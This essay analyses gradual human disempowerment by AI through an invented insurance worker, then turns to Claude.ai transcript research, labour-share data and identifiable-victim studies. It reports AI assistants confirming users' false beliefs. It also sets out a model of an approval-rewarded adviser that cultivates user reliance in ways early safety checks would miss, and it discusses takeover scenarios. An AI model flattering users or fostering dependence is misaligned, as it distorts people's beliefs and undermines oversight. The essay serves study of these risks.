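In the fourth year the tool begins to settle most claims by itself. Customers who used to wait five weeks for their money get it within the hour. The insurer may well be right to make this change. Collins notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026) that research since 1954 has found statistical prediction outperforming human judgement in some fields. Denise keeps her job and deals with complaints. Her union once won a raise by threatening to strike, but a strike would now delay very few payments,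 so nobody proposes one. Losing this bargaining power is probably the most important thing that happens to her in the story, even though she has nothing to report on the day it happens.

When Callum turns eighteen, insurers have almost stopped offering apprenticeships, and he decides against pursuing one. He spends most evenings talking to an AI companion that is more patient than his friends or his mother.

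Denise loses her job in the eighth year, with a generous pay-off. The government now gets most of its revenue from AI companies and pays every adult an allowance larger than her old salary. Her healthcare is better and she has time for the garden. She is better off, and would say so if asked.

Suppose her real income doubles over her lifetime while the economy grows a hundredfold. Her share of the economy's output then falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich or get richer while losing influence. They contrast it with *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall.

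Scarcity could turn the one into the other. In Robert Wiblin's interview *David Duvenaud on why ‘aligned AI’ could still kill democracy* (2025), Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, expects things to look good for the average human in the short run, and perhaps for a long time. He expects the frightening phase to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or power, runs short again. If the land and energy Denise needs came to cost ten times as much while her income only doubled, she could afford a fifth as much of them as before, even if entertainment still cost almost nothing.

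By then Denise is seventy. She and Callum vote for a party that promises cheap housing and human oversight of AI. The party wins but delivers neither because, as Duvenaud predicts of such parties, it has no workable way to slow automation without falling behind its rivals. When Callum tries to organise a march, an AI system warns the police before he has set a date.

This story is hard to see from Denise's side because she is comfortable in the middle of it, but not every version includes that comfortable period. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway from widespread AI use to job losses to people who can't afford to survive. If that happened, any analyst who followed Denise would find the harm soon after her last day at work. The harm would be harder to see if someone compensated her.

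BlueDot Impact's *gradual disempowerment summary* (2025) describes a comfortable version of gradual loss of influence from one person's point of view. The reader arrives in 2040 to find plenty of money and charming AI companions, then realises that they have no power to do anything in the world. But BlueDot was summarising Kulveit and colleagues, so it knew what the character should notice. Someone who really lived there might notice only the companions and miss their own loss of power.

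The table sorts the steps of both stories by what an analyst would learn from following Denise. Nobody has tested this, so the entries are judgements about what a competent analyst would learn.

| Scenario | Causal step | What reaches Denise | What a person-first analysis does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A model acquires goals its makers did not intend | Nothing | Misses it |
| Takeover | Governments race and decide against a pause | A news item | Misses its importance |
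| Takeover | AI systems kill people or seize control | Her own death, or life under their rule | Records it too late |
| Gradual | AI makes workers more productive | Shorter hours and higher pay | Records it as a benefit |
| Gradual | Strikes stop hurting employers | Nothing, unless somebody calls one | Misses it, unless the analyst asks what she could refuse to do |
| Gradual | Young people stop learning skills | Callum's choice at eighteen | Records the choice, but not that millions are making it |
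| Gradual | AI replaces workers | Redundancy | Records it at once |
| Gradual | The state stops needing citizens' taxes | An allowance | Records it as a benefit |
| Gradual | AI systems shape most of the culture | Callum's companion | Records the friendship, misses the effect on public opinion |
| Gradual | Votes and protests lose their effect | Broken promises over several elections | Records it late |
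| Gradual | Land or energy runs short | Bills she can't pay | Records it, probably too late |

Denise's redundancy is the only warning sign that is both early and obvious. An analyst who asked what was hurting her would find it immediately and would probably recommend the allowance. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, the allowance makes her depend on a state that doesn't depend on her. So an analyst who starts from one person could identify the right event and still recommend a remedy that makes the later steps worse.

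Tracking what Denise can refuse, instead of how well she lives, would help the analyst while keeping the focus on one person. If the analyst knew to ask each year what she could stop doing and who would mind, the answer would change in the fourth year, well before she lost her job.

It also changes which remedy looks best. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI and give everyone a sum of money that they must by law invest, spending only the interest. Denise would then own something, and would not need a politician to renew her allowance every year. One of the paper's authors objected that property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. A reply posted on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

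### Aristocrats, pensioners and being needed

Denise's loss of influence may not matter if she goes on living well. Matthew Barnett raised this objection in a January 2025 comment on a forum post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that people don't generally regret it. The Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence without necessarily making individual aristocrats worse off, and left most other people much better off. Humans could likewise keep land, businesses and investments and trade them with AI systems, much as retired people live comfortably today without working.

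Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what law would mean to AIs that were much stronger than humans. Barnett replied that every person is already at the mercy of everyone else combined, yet few people live in fear of this because legal systems protect them. Turner then objected that the comparison with retired people left something out, because if AIs earned better returns on their investments than humans did, they would eventually own nearly everything.

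Duvenaud takes the opposite view in the interview, though he isn't answering Barnett. He argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He also uses the example of the aristocrats, but believes they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms, despite having owned the land and had all the political connections. He admits that keeping humans alive would be cheap, and that he has no conclusive argument against their keeping some small income forever. But he worries that the legal owners of an enormous economy they neither run nor understand would be very vulnerable.

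Part of the disagreement is moral. Barnett thinks AIs may themselves have interests that count, so a civilisation in which they flourished and humans had little power could still be good. An analyst who starts from Denise has in effect already chosen to look at a human's life. Duvenaud replies to a similar point from Wiblin that it would be really surprising if the best possible world required existing humans to die. He would keep humans in charge and let them decide later what future to build.

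The factual part is hard to test. Duvenaud also expects a comfortable period, so Denise being content at sixty would not favor either view. Historians could check estate records to see whether the aristocrats became poorer, but even a clear answer would not apply well to Denise. The aristocrats were a few thousand families, and the laws that protected their land also protected the property of shopkeepers and factory owners, who wanted those laws for themselves. Denise would need AI companies, or the governments they fund, to keep wanting laws that protect her.

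Rentier states offer a better comparison. Researchers could look at whether citizens lose rights, and later income, as oil pays for more of the government's budget, and whether this also happens in countries that already had strong courts and elections. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, is an obvious case. It would favour Barnett if protections hold wherever institutions were already strong, and Duvenaud if they weaken even there. The most direct evidence would come from the first places where AI companies pay most of the taxes, and from what the courts there decide when residents and data centres compete for the same land or electricity. That evidence might arrive only after the residents had lost the influence they would need to act on it.

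### Can the response wait?

Davidson thinks people could mostly stop a gradual loss of influence. It would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened, with much better AI to help, and if everyone really were losing everything, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. By the time a takeover is apparent, however, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AIs or humans will be working to make the response fail. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs doing research, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, could spend years trying to fix it.

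Denise's redundancy partly supports him, because mass unemployment would be impossible to miss and politicians would have to react. But she loses her leverage four years before she loses her job, and once the allowance arrives she has less reason to complain.

Some of the replies concern lock-in. In Fenwick's *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), a profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a board that overrules its AI sees the share price fall, and officials discover that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen, because whoever tries to reverse course first loses out.

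Another reply is that people may struggle to coordinate. One of the paper's authors pointed out in the comments that even when cooperation would benefit everyone, there is often no obviously fair way to split the gains. The author also imagines leaders accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. The more leaders accept, the harder it is for the rest to refuse and stay competitive. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over how citizens think and behave, making it harder for people to organise.

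Davidson's best objection to all this is to ask how exactly Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. There aren't many of them, they could ask truthful AI for advice, and they would badly want to stay in charge. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His objection is also person-first, with powerful people in place of Denise, and it exposes a real gap in the system-level account, which covers incentives in much more detail than how any particular leader would lose power.

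In reply, one author brought up the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has almost no say in how they are set or spent. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power through subtle drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. That seems right, and it makes kings a poor model for a loss of power that nobody fights over. What happens to the leaders matters a lot for whether all of humanity has lost control, but it matters less to Denise, who has lost hers either way.

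The two dangers may also combine. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual loss of human influence, and then humans get alignment wrong or a much faster takeover happens. He considers ordinary research on loss of control massively underfunded in absolute terms. He thinks research on how to align a whole civilisation is even more neglected relative to its importance, but also much harder to make progress on.

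Davidson's argument gives a good reason to put takeover first when the work is urgent. Its case for waiting is strongest for measures that would work equally well later, such as a tax on AI companies, and much weaker for protections that people can win only while they themselves are still needed.

### What people might do about it

Denise and Callum have been passive so far. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises published scenarios for the same passivity. He argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual for a period of disruptive technological change. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American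 screenwriters went on strike partly for rules about AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were.

He also thinks the scenarios neglect how people interpret events. People act on what they believe, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. If Denise's colleagues blame AI for redundancies that were due to bad management, the political effect may be the same as if AI had caused them. People will also interpret AI differently. Callum might become so attached to his companion that he votes for whoever promises to protect it, or he might come to resent it as one more thing telling him what to do. Jedlička imagines such reactions dividing people into two political blocs, one whose livelihoods depend on AI and one whose livelihoods it has destroyed. He expects the outcome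 to vary from country to country because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

His own proposal is the *social singularity*, the point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before such AI exists. A forecast of disempowerment could then help to prevent it. The forecast is reaching the public. In October 2026 the American broadcaster CBS News ran *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which reported researchers' view that the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now.

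Jedlička argues persuasively that people would fight, but much less persuasively that they would win. He concedes that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect, that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues mention resistance but don't work the conflict out in detail. They expect competition to remove companies that hold out, and AI-run security forces to stop revolts early. They could also point out that the government that put down the Luddites still needed English workers afterwards.

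Starting from a person restores some of the agency that Jedlička finds missing, but only if the analyst asks what that person could do. If the analyst asks only what happened to Denise, she appears as a victim, and may seem even more passive than the public in a model of a whole society, where people can at least vote. In the fourth year, Denise knows which claims the tool gets wrong, her union still has members, and for a few more months the insurer needs experienced staff to correct the tool's mistakes. By the eighth year, none of that is true. A person-first account could therefore date the last moment when her refusal would have caused anyone a problem, while labour's share of national income might fall smoothly through that date with no visible change.

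One person's life can't show whether a refusal would spread. If fifty handlers are deciding whether to walk out, each will want to know how many others are going. Jedlička notes that revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. To model the walkout, an analyst would need to include Denise's colleagues, her manager and probably a minister, and describe how they would react to one another. An analyst who does this has begun to model a system, though its parts are people who can refuse.

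## Can a society-wide loss of influence be measured in individual people?

Gradual disempowerment is a claim about whole societies, but if it has started, some of it might show in what individuals do. Millions of people now ask an AI what to believe, whom to trust and what to text their partners, and AI companies keep the transcripts for at least a while. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a week of these transcripts for signs that users were losing control of their own lives. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant they studied. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

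### What the transcripts contained

The team needed a definition they could apply to a single chat. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into putting the economy above wildlife when that isn't what she cares about. Or she could understand the facts and want to save the forest, but run out of time and let an AI write a public comment that misstates her position.

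A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the team mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with nothing relevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as a success even if the human chose "severe".

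Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues don't count vulnerability as disempowerment, only as something that may make it more likely. They calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severe vulnerability. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

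In the typical case of distorted belief, the AI agreed with the user rather than inventing anything. Some users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and the AI told them they were right. Other users asked the AI for the exact wording of messages to romantic partners and appeared to send them unchanged.

The team found much less evidence of harm that had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%, and the team detected no cases of distorted value judgement. One group of users sent messages that the AI had drafted, regretted it, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message will never tell the AI. That's plausible, but errors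 by the rating model could also make the measured rates too high. Two false alarms in every 10,000 conversations would account for about two-fifths of the apparent false beliefs.

To look for a trend, the team used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Users moved towards riskier topics over the year, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The team draws no conclusion about the cause. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase might also reflect people becoming more willing to confide in an AI, or a change in who leaves ratings. For example, if newer models make fewer basic mistakes, users will send fewer ordinary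 complaints, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated interactions.

In the same ratings, users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have come away believing something false. Approval fell below average only when there were signs that users had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their values, probably because those signs often included regret. A satisfaction survey would therefore miss much of the problem, as it would with Christiano's contented investors.

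The team looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. If a woman asked for help with one email in March and couldn't answer her sister without an AI by October, her conversations would appear as unrelated chats, most of them harmless.

### What the definition leaves out

Sharma and colleagues exclude several kinds of loss. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Deferring to somebody else doesn't count by itself. Living in a world that doesn't match one's values doesn't count either, as when someone who cares about deep friendships has friends who have all moved away.

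The last exclusion matters most here. Denise, the invented insurance worker, is in her fourth year with the claims tool. She knows that it settles most claims, wants her union to be strong, and votes and speaks accordingly. By this definition she is fully empowered, even in the week that a strike stops threatening her employer.

The paper describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything measured in the study, because gradual disempowerment narrows the range of actions open to people. According to the paper, it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, but the two may be connected. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and the humans in them often let the AI's values into the work, more and more of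 the work that matters to the economy and culture would express values that the people doing it don't hold.

The editor of a local newspaper might let an AI assistant decide which stories matter. The paper could then publish three times as much as its rival, which would have to copy the method or close. Nobody in the town, including the editor, would have chosen the new priorities.

This mechanism is reasonable, but the study supports only the part about some people handing over decisions that involve their values. It has no evidence that these people outcompete others. The rates were also highest in users' private lives, where competition matters less. Users handed over decisions about personal relationships most often and career decisions second, but choosing a job with an AI's help is different from letting the AI's values into the work itself.

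### An adviser that people can always ignore

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses mathematics instead of transcripts to study how much power a person can lose to an AI that only gives advice. Being able to ignore the advice may not protect people. Someone who at first checks an assistant's driving directions may stop checking after a few months, and a year later may be unable to find the route alone.

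The model tracks the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. This fraction grows when the adviser's messages encourage reliance and shrinks when they don't. Oberman then defines a disempowerment index:

*index = what the person could secure alone at the start − what the person can now expect to secure with the adviser*

Both terms use the person's original goals. The second also depends on how much of the advice they now follow, what the adviser recommends, and the situation they ended up in.

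Suppose a man makes ten decisions a week. Each offers a hard option that he values at 1 point, such as cooking dinner for his children, and an easy option that he values at 0. Alone, he would take the hard option every time and score 10. After a year with an assistant, he follows its advice automatically in three decisions out of ten, and it always recommends the easy option. His expected score is now 7 points a week, so the index is 10 − 7 = 3.

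If the assistant had recommended the hard option every time, he would still score 10 and the index would be zero. But he could guarantee himself only 7, because three of his decisions would change if an update changed the assistant's advice. Oberman tracks this guarantee separately and writes that kindness does not restore it.

Oberman's full model also gives less weight to later rounds and counts lasting damage. If the man sold his house on bad advice, he wouldn't get it back by learning to ignore the assistant. The index is negative when an adviser helps someone achieve more than they could have alone.

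An adviser has a reason to encourage reliance if its reward is the user's approval and reliant users approve more readily. Encouraging reliance lowers approval a little now, because the message is slightly less useful, but raises it later. Whether the later gain outweighs the initial loss depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one of Oberman's worked cases, the best strategy is just to answer in sessions of 15 rounds, but to build some dependence first in sessions of 16. A safety check on the first day would detect no problem in either case.

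The model assumes that a user who becomes more reliant will rate the same answer more highly than before. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are consistent with this assumption but don't test it, because the study compared ratings of different conversations.

Oberman leaves out changes in what the person wants, which Sharma and colleagues tried to detect, and the decline of unaided skills. Since the model contains one person and one adviser, he describes its guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". Adding up the index for every adult in a country would not show whether those adults could change anything together.

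### Fifty good decisions

Adding up fails because one person's decision can affect what everyone else can do. Suppose Denise's employer offers each of its fifty claims handlers £500 to write down how they make difficult decisions, so it can train the tool. This year the handlers' power to strike is worth a £2,000 raise to each of them. Each handler who takes the money makes a strike less effective, which lowers everyone's raise by £40.

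Denise's first instinct is to refuse, because she thinks accepting would cost her most of her raise. She asks an AI assistant, which correctly tells her that accepting would bring in £500 and cost her £40, leaving her £460 better off whatever the others do. The other forty-nine get the same answer. All fifty accept. Each gains £500 but loses £2,000, so they all end up £1,500 worse off and with no power to strike.

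If the handlers care only about their own households, all fifty conversations pass Sharma and colleagues' test, because the facts were right, the values were the handlers' own, and each handler acted on those values. If Denise cared about her colleagues' pay as much as her own, accepting would go against her values, because it earns her £500 but costs the fifty of them £2,000 in total. Someone who knew that about her could detect part of the collective loss in her transcript, but she might never mention her colleagues to the assistant.

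The reverse can also happen. Suppose the assistant falsely tells each handler that the employer will sack anyone who accepts, and all fifty refuse. Each now holds a false belief and has acted on it, so each is situationally disempowered. Yet they keep their raise and their power to strike, and each is £1,500 better off than if they had all known the truth.

Both results are possible because one person or group can lose control of a situation while another keeps it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out. The fifty handlers can each still set goals, but they have lost the means to pursue one as a group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that individually reasonable decisions to delegate to AI can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge or reverse decisions.

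### Workers' falling share of American income

No transcript could show how a country divides its income. In the third quarter of 2026, workers in US businesses outside farming received 53.0% of the value of those businesses' output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A broader measure from the Commerce Department compares employees' pay and benefits with all income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that on this measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

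Small movements in these numbers mean little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics originally put the share for the first quarter at 53.7%, and GDN Online reported 52.9% for the second. The latest figure, 53.0% for the third quarter, is the lowest on record even though it is above the 52.9% reported earlier, because the government revised the underlying data in September.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we would expect the share to fall, but the fall started long before today's AI. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*, and has dropped by roughly 11 points since. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, among other causes, and mentions automation and possibly AI as more recent ones. The national figure can't show how much of the latest fall is due to AI, but comparing industries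 that adopted AI early with similar industries that didn't would help.

Workers can also become richer while their share falls. Hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. On average, an American who earned $30 an hour would have gained the equivalent of 30 cents.

The share also doesn't show who receives the rest. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Some of that belongs to workers who own shares, often through their pensions. If every household owned an equal part of every company, a shift from wages to profits wouldn't make the public as a whole poorer. But people could still lose influence, because small shareholders can't go on strike the way workers can.

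Labour's share of income can also rise while workers lose influence. In a recession, profits may fall faster than pay even as workers lose their jobs and bargaining power. The share measures how a country divides its income, which is only one source of influence.

### Little influence now, or none ever again

Even a perfect measure of people's influence today wouldn't show whether a catastrophe was under way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses H_agency, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence humans have at a given time. It uses a separate quantity, Q_agency, for the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence, given some hazardous process such as widespread delegation to AI. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q_agency.

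In one hypothetical country, a foreign army has taken control and citizens decide almost nothing, but the army is likely to leave within a few years. This country might have an H_agency of 0.1 and a Q_agency of 0.9. In a second country, people are rich and still win most of the political arguments they care about, but they are handing over their courts, tax offices and power stations to AI systems that soon nobody will know how to replace. This country might have an H_agency of 0.7 and a Q_agency of 0.4. Life is clearly worse in the first country, but its chance of permanent loss is 10%, compared with 60% in the second.

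Nobody can assign such numbers precisely, and the paper offers no calibrated scale. It also does not specify how influence is divided among people. An H_agency of 0.7 could describe a country where everyone has some say, or one where a dozen executives have nearly all the influence.

Chat transcripts and the labour share are at best evidence about H_agency. If workers' share of income fell to 20%, that would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that they could never regain what they had lost. Evidence about Q_agency would have to show whether people can still take decisions away from an AI system, replace it, or change the rules that govern it.

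Some of this can be tested on a small scale. A hospital that schedules its nurses with AI could switch the software off for one week a year and ask the staff to write the rota themselves. If nobody remembered how, the hospital would have lost its ability to go back to scheduling without AI, even if every nurse's own conversations with AI looked healthy. One hospital would reveal very little about a country, but if hundreds of hospitals, courts and tax offices ran similar tests every year, a rising failure rate would be an early warning that the transcripts and income figures could not provide.

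## Do people give more to one identified victim than to many statistical ones?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people give more to one identified victim than to many statistical ones, mostly by asking them for small donations. The early experiments largely found that they do, but larger recent ones mostly find little or no difference. A difference would be natural to expect, because people can feel sorry for a patient who waited forty minutes for a nurse, whereas a test of whether hundreds of hospitals could work without AI would produce a failure rate.

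### Schelling's girl and four explanations

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, people would swamp the post office with small change for her. But if they heard that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients would die as a result, he thought few would write a cheque. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) gives the real case of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987. Americans sent her family more than $700,000.

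Schelling's two cases, a gift to a child and a tax that helps strangers, differ in too many ways to show what moves people. Jenni and Loewenstein picked out four differences that might matter. People usually know more about an identified victim, which makes her vivid. She will certainly die without help, while statistical deaths are only expected. She is a group of one, so saving her saves everyone in the group. And people judge her case after something has gone wrong, but judge statistical risks beforehand.

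To separate the four, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of cases that differed mainly in one of them, with the same number of lives at stake in both cases. Eighty-six people rated how important it was to act in each case, answering other questions in between, and 41 others compared the two cases directly. The table shows how many people favoured one case over the other. The rest treated them as equal.

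| Proposed cause | The two cases | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary driving to see her parents, or an undescribed person, badly hurt in a crash | 8 favoured the secretary, 13 the other | 4 and 1 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt that will kill exactly ten people, or an allergy expected to kill about ten | 26 favoured the certain deaths, 6 the expected ones | 11 and 8 |
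| Proportion saved | All 25 yearly deaths at one motorway junction, or 25 of the 50,000 on all American roads | 44 favoured the junction, 13 all roads | 21 and 3 |
| Before or after | Someone already exposed to a deadly pesticide, or about to be | 12 favoured the person already exposed, 24 the other | 7 and 9 |

Only the proportion had a clear effect both ways. In a second study, visitors to Pittsburgh airport read about a junction where two pedestrians had died in the past year. They gave a safety project there higher priority when told these were two of the four deaths at the junction than when told they were two of 1,700 in the state, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Vividness again failed to increase concern. People who read about a man or woman trapped under a collapsed garage said they cared least when they also saw a photograph, but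 this difference could easily be due to chance.

Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be only a preference for saving a large share of a group. They also acknowledged another possible explanation for the first study, that a plan to end all deaths at one junction may sound more likely to work. Under either explanation, someone has to choose the group, because the same two pedestrians belong to a junction, a city and a state.

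### A victim somebody has already chosen

Loewenstein doubted that proportion fully explained the effect. He and Deborah Small looked for a way to identify victims without revealing anything about them. In Small and Loewenstein (2003), *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, 76 students each started with $10, and half then drew a card that took it away. Each student who still had money could share it with one who had lost it, identified only by a number. Students who drew that number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

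Small and Loewenstein then approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for a survey, and showed them an appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. One version of the letter said the charity had already chosen a family from a list, and the other said it would choose one. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it had not.

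This is the cleanest evidence for the effect, because a sympathetic face or a sad story can't explain the difference. But it is still weak evidence. The students came in groups of about ten, and everyone in a group got the same instructions, so the first experiment compared only a few sessions. The second result was right at the threshold of significance.

### One sick child, eight sick children, and Rokia

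Two years later, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested whether identifying victims also increases giving to a group. They told 112 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, and asked what they would pay towards treatment. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that these students pledged 47% more for an identified child than for an anonymous one. They pledged 34% less for eight identified children than for eight anonymous ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Identification increased pledges only for the single child, a pattern psychologists call the *single-victim* or *singularity* effect.

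Fewer than about thirty students read each version of the appeal. In three of the four versions, the standard deviation of the pledges, a measure of their spread, was larger than the average pledge, so a few very generous students could have moved the averages a lot. However, Kogut and Ritov got similar results in another study with real money.

In the best-known experiments, from 2007, Small, Loewenstein and the psychologist Paul Slovic let people give away part of $5 they had just earned. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about food shortages that affected millions. When the appeal combined Rokia with the statistics, they gave $1.43. If that result is right, adding statistics to a victim's story may remove much of the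 sympathy the story would have attracted by itself.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic also tried to make people think harder by having some participants do arithmetic before deciding, while others described their feelings. Those who did the arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much, and gave almost no more to the statistical victims. Teaching people about the identifiable victim effect had much the same result. So deliberation seemed to make people less generous to Rokia but no more generous to anyone else. This would be worrying for anyone who trains analysts to distrust moving stories, since the analysts might just end up caring less.

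### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a very small correlation, 0.05, between identifying the victim and receiving more help. If donations followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the identified victim would give more than a random person who saw the statistical victims about 53 times in 100. The effect was reliable mainly in particular circumstances, such as when an appeal for money included a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for needing help.

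Even 0.05 was probably too high. Experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published, so an average of published studies tends to exaggerate its size. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same set of studies in 2023 and found moderate evidence of this bias. Majumder and colleagues report a corrected estimate of 0.002 for the correlation, which would turn the 53 times in 100 into about 50.1. The data were roughly fifteen times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

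Maier and colleagues also repeated part of the 2007 work. An online catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, lists this as the only attempt so far and marks it as failed. Identification explained essentially none of the variation in donations (at most about 0.3%). The finding about deliberation depended on people giving more to Rokia than to the statistical victims, so it is also in doubt.

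Majumder and colleagues also replicated Kogut and Ritov's experiment online. Of the 2,003 Americans who completed it, 1,835 remained after planned exclusions. Each person imagined having earned $5 and said how much of it they would give towards a $500,000 drug that would save either one child or eight. They offered $2.75 for one identified child and $2.85 for one anonymous child, compared with $2.72 for eight identified children and $2.70 for eight anonymous ones.

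The team had added versions in which the children were explicitly American or Russian. People offered more for American children, an average of $2.87, than for Russian ones, an average of $2.40. Identifying a victim can reduce what people give because it also tells them which group the victim belongs to.

### What the replications left out

Both replications used imaginary money. People who give up nothing may offer about $3 to anyone, so a difference that appears with real money could disappear. Majumder and colleagues also capped donations at $5, while Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum. Many of the Americans chose the maximum, which can hide a difference between two popular causes.

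*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) partly fills the first gap. Its 3,671 participants made choices that affected their own payment and a donation to a real child through the charity Children International. In one experiment, the researchers had either already picked the child or would pick one later, much as Small and Loewenstein had done. In the other, some participants saw the child's photograph, name, age, gender and nationality. When participants knew what each choice would mean for the child, neither kind of identification made them more generous.

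But participants could choose only between two fixed options, so the choice could have missed an effect on how much people give. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment, students gave larger amounts when they already had the recipient's number, but the share who gave anything barely changed, from 81% to 85%. A choice between two options is less likely to have missed the effect in the Habitat for Humanity experiment, where the share who gave anything rose from 57% to 70%.

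Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review of replications in research on giving, led by René Bekkers of VU Amsterdam. About 60% of the replications agreed with the original study. The identifiable victim effect was among the findings that failed to replicate, both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

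A much larger project collected 2.7 million decisions from 257,000 people in 203 countries through an online game. According to the abstract on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the identifiable victim effect and the other effects it examined varied substantially with the materials used and often reversed direction. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, points out that the players chose to take part and that nearly all their choices were hypothetical. Players could win real money only in the early weeks, which produced 18,820 of the decisions.

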